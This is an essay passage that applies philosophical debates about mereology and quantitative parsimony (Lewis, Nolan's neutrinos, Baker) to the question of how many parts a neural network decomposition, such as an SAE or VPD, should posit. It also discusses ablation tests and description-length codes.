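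Lewis replied that the sum is not a further commitment. He wrote that a fusion of cats is "nothing over and above the cats that compose it" (quoted in Varzi 2000, *Mereological Commitments*). The cats and their fusion are the same portion of reality, so an inventory that listed both would count it twice. Cotnoir, in *Composition as Identity*, agrees that it is natural to think of a whole as nothing more than its parts taken together. Some philosophers say that the parts together are identical to the whole, while others, including Lewis on Smid's reading, say only that the relation resembles identity.

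Varzi turned the ban on double counting into a rule that an inventory should cover everything, but no two of its entries should overlap. It can list a table, or the table's top and legs, but not both. The rule doesn't determine which inventory to use. A cashier counts five bananas, and the person who carries them upstairs counts one bunch. For the coloured shapes, the rule allows the dictionary of six latents or the dictionary of nine. Even if there is no penalty for extra parts, the combined set of fifteen is still wrong because it covers every blue square twice.

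Peter van Inwagen objected that a sum is a further object in addition to its parts. In *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent*, Hawley explains the objection with someone who believes in several objects but denies that they make up anything. None of those objects is identical to their sum, so this person would have to accept something new to accept the sum. Hawley also discusses objects that overlap almost completely, such as the many slightly different collections of particles that could each count as the same cat. Accepting one more of these adds almost nothing, but accepting many soon adds a lot. The same could be said of near-duplicate latents in a large dictionary.

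### From a whole to its parts

Lewis argued that someone who already accepts the parts takes on no further commitment by accepting the whole. Researchers who decompose a network start with the whole and name its parts, so they need an argument that the parts add no commitment beyond the whole. Smid gives one that relies on extensionality, the principle that composite objects are identical exactly when they have the same proper parts (parts other than the object itself).

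Suppose Argle believes in Tom, a cat with a tail, and Bargle believes in a cat just like Tom except that the tail isn't part of it. By extensionality, they believe in different cats. Argle can't believe in Tom and leave the tail's existence open, because Tom could not exist without it. Accepting the tail therefore adds no commitment beyond accepting Tom. Smid concludes that, within mereology, counting objects is different from counting commitments. Some philosophers reject extensionality, however, because they think a statue and its clay are two objects with the same parts.

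Smid's argument applies only to things that are already parts. This limits its use in defending free decomposition, because whether a given component is part of a weight matrix is often the point in dispute. Adding matrices differs from putting objects together, because matrices can cancel. A weight of 3 is the sum of 1 and 2, but also of 100 and −97. Researchers could choose any matrix of the right size, call it a component, and add a second component to make up the difference. If the components add up to the original weights, then nothing is missing, but the network may not use those components.

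Jonathan Schaffer's revision of Occam's razor offers another reason not to count a decomposition's parts against it. The traditional razor is the principle that theorists should not multiply entities without necessity. Schaffer would apply it only to fundamental entities, so entities derived from them would not count against a theory. On this view, a network's weights might be fundamental and its components derived. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra argue against the revision in *The Razor and the Laser*. Even if Schaffer is right, researchers could not use his principle to determine which of the many possible sets of components describes the network correctly.

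### Seventeen million neutrinos

Philosophers distinguish qualitative parsimony, which means positing few kinds of thing, from quantitative parsimony, which means positing few things of each kind. Lewis valued the first but saw no reason to value the second. By that standard, a decomposition into 10,000 rank-one subcomponents would be no worse than one into 100, because the subcomponents are all the same kind of thing.

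Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, argues that the number of things a theory posits matters, as well as the number of kinds. In beta decay, a form of radioactivity, an atom emits an electron but loses more energy than the electron carries away. In the 1930s, Wolfgang Pauli and Enrico Fermi explained the difference with one unseen particle, the neutrino. Seventeen million particles, each with a tiny share of the missing energy, would have explained it just as well and still added only one new kind of thing. Yet Nolan thinks Pauli and Fermi would rightly have dismissed such a theory.

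In Nolan's other example, Amedeo Avogadro explained the volumes of reacting gases by supposing that molecules of hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen have two atoms each. Four, or any other even number, would have fitted the same evidence. Nolan doesn't claim that we should always choose the smallest number, since other considerations can matter more.

The neutrino example also shows that a rule against idle parts is not enough. None of the seventeen million particles is idle, because removing any one would leave a little energy unaccounted for. Similarly, if someone replaced an SAE latent with ten identical ones, each a tenth as strong, removing any of the ten would change the reconstruction, even though nine of them would be unnecessary.

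Nolan adds that theorists should count each kind of thing separately. A mathematician who believes in infinitely many numbers can't defend positing seventeen million neutrinos by saying that they make no difference to the total. Similarly, it is more useful to compare 10,000 subcomponents with the number in other decompositions than with the network's 67 million weights, which make 10,000 look small.

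Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, offers a reason to prefer fewer things when many identical ones would add up to the same effect. Each kind of particle has a fixed amount of spin, and beta decay seemed to lose a spin of ½. One neutrino with a spin of ½ would account for the loss, and so would ten with a spin of 1/20 each. But no experiment had ever found a spin of 1/20 missing. Physicists who accept one neutrino can explain this by saying that particles with a spin of 1/20 don't exist, while those who accept ten need an extra law that neutrinos always appear in tens, and a reason for that law.

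Baker's argument suggests a way to tell useful divisions of a network from useless ones. If ten pieces of a component are always active together, a researcher has to explain why they never appear separately, and treating them as one component avoids the question. The three latents that replaced the broad base64 latent do appear separately, since they respond to digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. The argument therefore counts against splitting a component into pieces that are always active together, but not against feature splitting in general.

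Philosophers still disagree about why parsimony is a virtue and where it applies. Jansson and Tallant (2016), in *Quantitative parsimony*, defend it on probabilistic grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have made less progress justifying parsimony than justifying elegance, the other main kind of simplicity. Lange reports that Michael Huemer and Elliott Sober doubt that the best scientific reasons for parsimony carry over to philosophy.

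Their doubts matter for networks because disputes over decompositions can resemble disputes in either science or philosophy. Two decompositions that predict different results from an edit are like rival scientific theories. If two decompositions predict the same result for every possible experiment, choosing between them is more like choosing between philosophical theories. The shorter one may be more convenient, but its length would be weak evidence that it is true.

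### What extra parts do to an explanation

Parts have practical costs too. Someone has to state each part, label it and test the label. A free supply of parts also makes it easy to fit an explanation to any data. *Evaluating Explanations* addresses this problem with a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of them, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

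log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Adding an exception to rescue a failed prediction raises accuracy, but it also raises complexity. If complexity cost nothing, every exception that improved the fit would improve the explanation.

SAEs do poorly by this standard. Some latents help reconstruct an activation but hardly affect the model's output, so they act as free parameters for improving the fit. Researchers also enlarge the dictionary, or allow more latents to be active, without clear justification. *Evaluating Explanations* treats both practices as signs that an explanation may be ad hoc.

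Another virtue, co-explanation, is the extent to which an explanation accounts for observations together as well as separately:

co-explanation = log P(all the observations) − Σ log P(each observation)

Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½. If the observations are independent under that explanation, the probability of both is ¼ and co-explanation is zero. If the explanation traces both to one part, so that they occur together or not at all, the probability of both is ½ and co-explanation is one bit. A part that contributes to many behaviours can therefore be worth more than one that accounts for a single observation. *Evaluating Explanations* gives the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns and are reused in many tasks. It compares a list of features alone to a list of beetle species compiled without learning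 how they evolved or interact.

Simplicity has at least three measures. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can disagree. Suppose each input has ten properties, and each property has ten possible values. A dictionary with a latent for every combination of values has 100 million times as many entries as one with a latent for every value, and takes about 100 million times as many bits to write out. But a short program could generate the larger dictionary by adding up the smaller one's directions in every combination, so the two have almost the same complexity. If parsimony instead means the number of active latents, the larger dictionary is more parsimonious, because each input activates one latent instead of ten.

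Someone who wants to penalize a decomposition for its parts therefore has to choose a measure. Counting the parts is the most obvious choice, but it treats a complicated part and a simple one as equal, and researchers don't always agree on what counts as one part.

### A price that depends on the purpose

Williams and colleagues draw on philosophers who define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. On this definition, what counts as a part depends on what researchers want to explain, so a nerve cell's firing can be a single step in one explanation and a whole mechanism in another.

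Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it in different ways. They argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition.

A finer division can then be worth the extra parts for one task and not for another. Someone building a filter to detect base64 text needs only the broad latent and would gain nothing from reading three labels, but someone who wants to change how a model handles digits in base64 text may need all three. In a real case, Bushnaq and colleagues changed a model's predictions about emoticons by editing the direction that one subcomponent writes. They needed a piece small enough to change by itself, even though the full decomposition had thousands of others.

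The same researchers suggest deciding how robust a decomposition should be by asking which ablations people are likely to perform, and on which inputs. If the decomposition holds up in those cases, failures elsewhere may not matter much. They would also like to replace the present importance values with adjustable cut-offs, so that one decomposition could give a short, rough account or a long, accurate one. The number of parts would then depend on the accuracy required.

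Unless the purpose is fixed before the test, people could defend any decomposition by finding a purpose that suits it. Practical needs are also harder to specify for some purposes. A researcher who edits emoticon predictions knows roughly which inputs matter, but one who wants to show that a model will never lie doesn't know in advance which inputs might make it lie, and may need a much longer list of parts.

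### Whether the cost lies in the network or the explanation

Occam's razor concerns what theorists posit. As Nolan points out, positing more entities doesn't add any to the world. But the number of neutrinos per decay was also a fact about the world, so a theory that posited two would have been false as well as wasteful.

Neural networks are unusual because researchers already know every weight. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a paradox in which people have this complete low-level knowledge of a network and still don't understand it. Naming a component therefore leaves the network unchanged but adds a claim about it, such as that the component is necessary for closing brackets and unnecessary elsewhere.

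*Composition and plethological innocence* distinguishes qualitative commitments, about what kinds of things exist, from quantitative commitments, about how many things exist. A belief that something of a certain kind exists can add a qualitative commitment without adding a quantitative one, if the thing was already counted. Calling some existing weights a bracket-closing mechanism could do this, because the weights were already there but the claim about what they do is new and could be false. A decomposition with more parts usually makes more such claims, and each one needs evidence.

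Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the network itself determines more than this. They argue that a trained network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the structures it learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer and its outputs match the network's outputs. If they are right, dividing one learned mechanism into five misdescribes the network, and penalizing a decomposition for its number of parts is useful mainly for avoiding such mistakes.

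So far there is little evidence that the explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for a network with six hidden neurons, and VPD produces different subcomponents when only the random seed changes. Matching the activations doesn't always determine the number of parts either, since the dictionaries of six and nine latents reproduce exactly the same activations. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a reader must first accept that networks other than toy models have true mechanisms.

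The effort of stating and understanding parts belongs more clearly to the explanation, but bits measure it imperfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see understanding as a form of compression, but note that a zip file is shorter than the original and not obviously easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues count the effort of interpretation separately because it depends on the reader. Two readers could agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether a finer division was worth the extra effort.

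### Whether an ablation test can replace a price

If the main problem with not penalizing extra components is that a decomposition can then fit anything, a strict test might be enough to solve it. VPD's ablation test, for example, rules out a lookup table with one component per data point. *Evaluating Explanations* also puts validity before simplicity. An explanation must first describe the model itself, refer to real entities in it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. Simplicity is only a reason to choose between explanations that meet these conditions, and it can't make up for a false claim about the network.

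However, passing the ablation test leaves the number of parts open. Even the whole network passes if it counts as a single component.

The test doesn't rule out needless copies either, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a subcomponent is divided into two identical halves. Wherever the original is needed, both halves stay in place. Elsewhere, VPD multiplies the halves by masks m₁ and m₂, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Together they contribute

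(m₁ + m₂)/2

times the original. This average also lies between 0 and 1, so the original already had to pass the test at that strength. The halves pass whenever the original does, and so would any number of equal copies. Like the seventeen million neutrinos, none of the copies is idle, but all except one are unnecessary. VPD's penalty on importance is what discourages them. The stable count that VPD gives as capacity grows therefore depends on a price as well as on the ablation test.

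The test can also favour coarser divisions. The adversary can choose a different mask for each of two separate subcomponents, but must use the same mask for both if they are grouped into one component, so there are fewer ways for the test to fail. For example, two subcomponents that cancel whenever they are equally strong both count as needed when they are separate. Grouped into one component, they can be removed together, and the number of needed components falls from two to zero. The test therefore partly penalises finer divisions, although nobody chose the size of the penalty.

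Tests for circuits have similar limits. Researchers often ask that a circuit be complete, meaning that removing any group of its nodes affects the circuit and the full model in similar ways. They also ask that it be minimal, meaning that each node makes a difference in at least some conditions. Minimality only excludes nodes that make no difference, so two circuits of different sizes can both satisfy it. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always identify a single one, because several can tie. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, a circuit can't always be complete and minimal while also matching the model's behaviour.

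### Whether the code brings the arbitrariness back

The number of bits needed to describe a decomposition depends on the code. Someone could design a code in which a single 0 stands for their favourite decomposition, which would then have the shortest description. So although counting bits seems more objective than choosing the number of parts by hand, people must agree on a code before they can say which decomposition has the shortest description.

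Choosing a code means deciding in advance which decompositions are plausible. Gauderis and colleagues use the standard relation between code length and probability, in which a description of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. If an extra component adds 16 bits, the longer decomposition is treated as 65,536 times less likely, before counting any bits the component saves. If it adds 10 bits, the factor is 1,024.

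A theorem about program length limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same object differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. This number doesn't grow with the object, so it hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can easily matter when two descriptions are close in length. In the example of the animal and its colour, dividing the model into separate paths saved only 352 bits, and a translator could be much longer.

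Gauderis and colleagues accept that their preferred code expresses a belief about what people find easy to understand. They add that someone who doesn't share this belief can still use the code in the hope that it is true. If it is false, the descriptions will be longer than necessary, but the person will not have asserted anything false about the network.

*Evaluating Explanations* credits MDL-SAEs, which minimize description length, with preventing unwanted feature splitting, providing a principled way to choose dictionary size, and making the explanation unique. However, the explanation can be unique only for a given code and level of error, and researchers choose both.

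Penalizing each part still has an advantage over choosing the number of parts directly, because researchers can vary the penalty and see whether the preferred number changes. Suppose a network has three equally accurate decompositions. One has 10 parts and needs 1,000 bits to describe their contents, another has 30 parts and needs 700 bits, and the third has 60 parts and needs 650 bits.

| Price per part | Total for 10 parts | Total for 30 parts | Total for 60 parts |
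|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1,010 | 730 | 710 |
| 5 bits | 1,050 | 850 | 950 |
| 20 bits | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,850 |

The decomposition into 30 parts has the shortest description if each part adds between about 1.7 and 15 bits. People who disagree about the exact number of bits per part could therefore still agree on 30 parts. If every small change in the bits per part changed the preferred number of parts, the count would mostly reflect the coding scheme. Bushnaq and colleagues could run a similar check on VPD by varying α when they group subcomponents.
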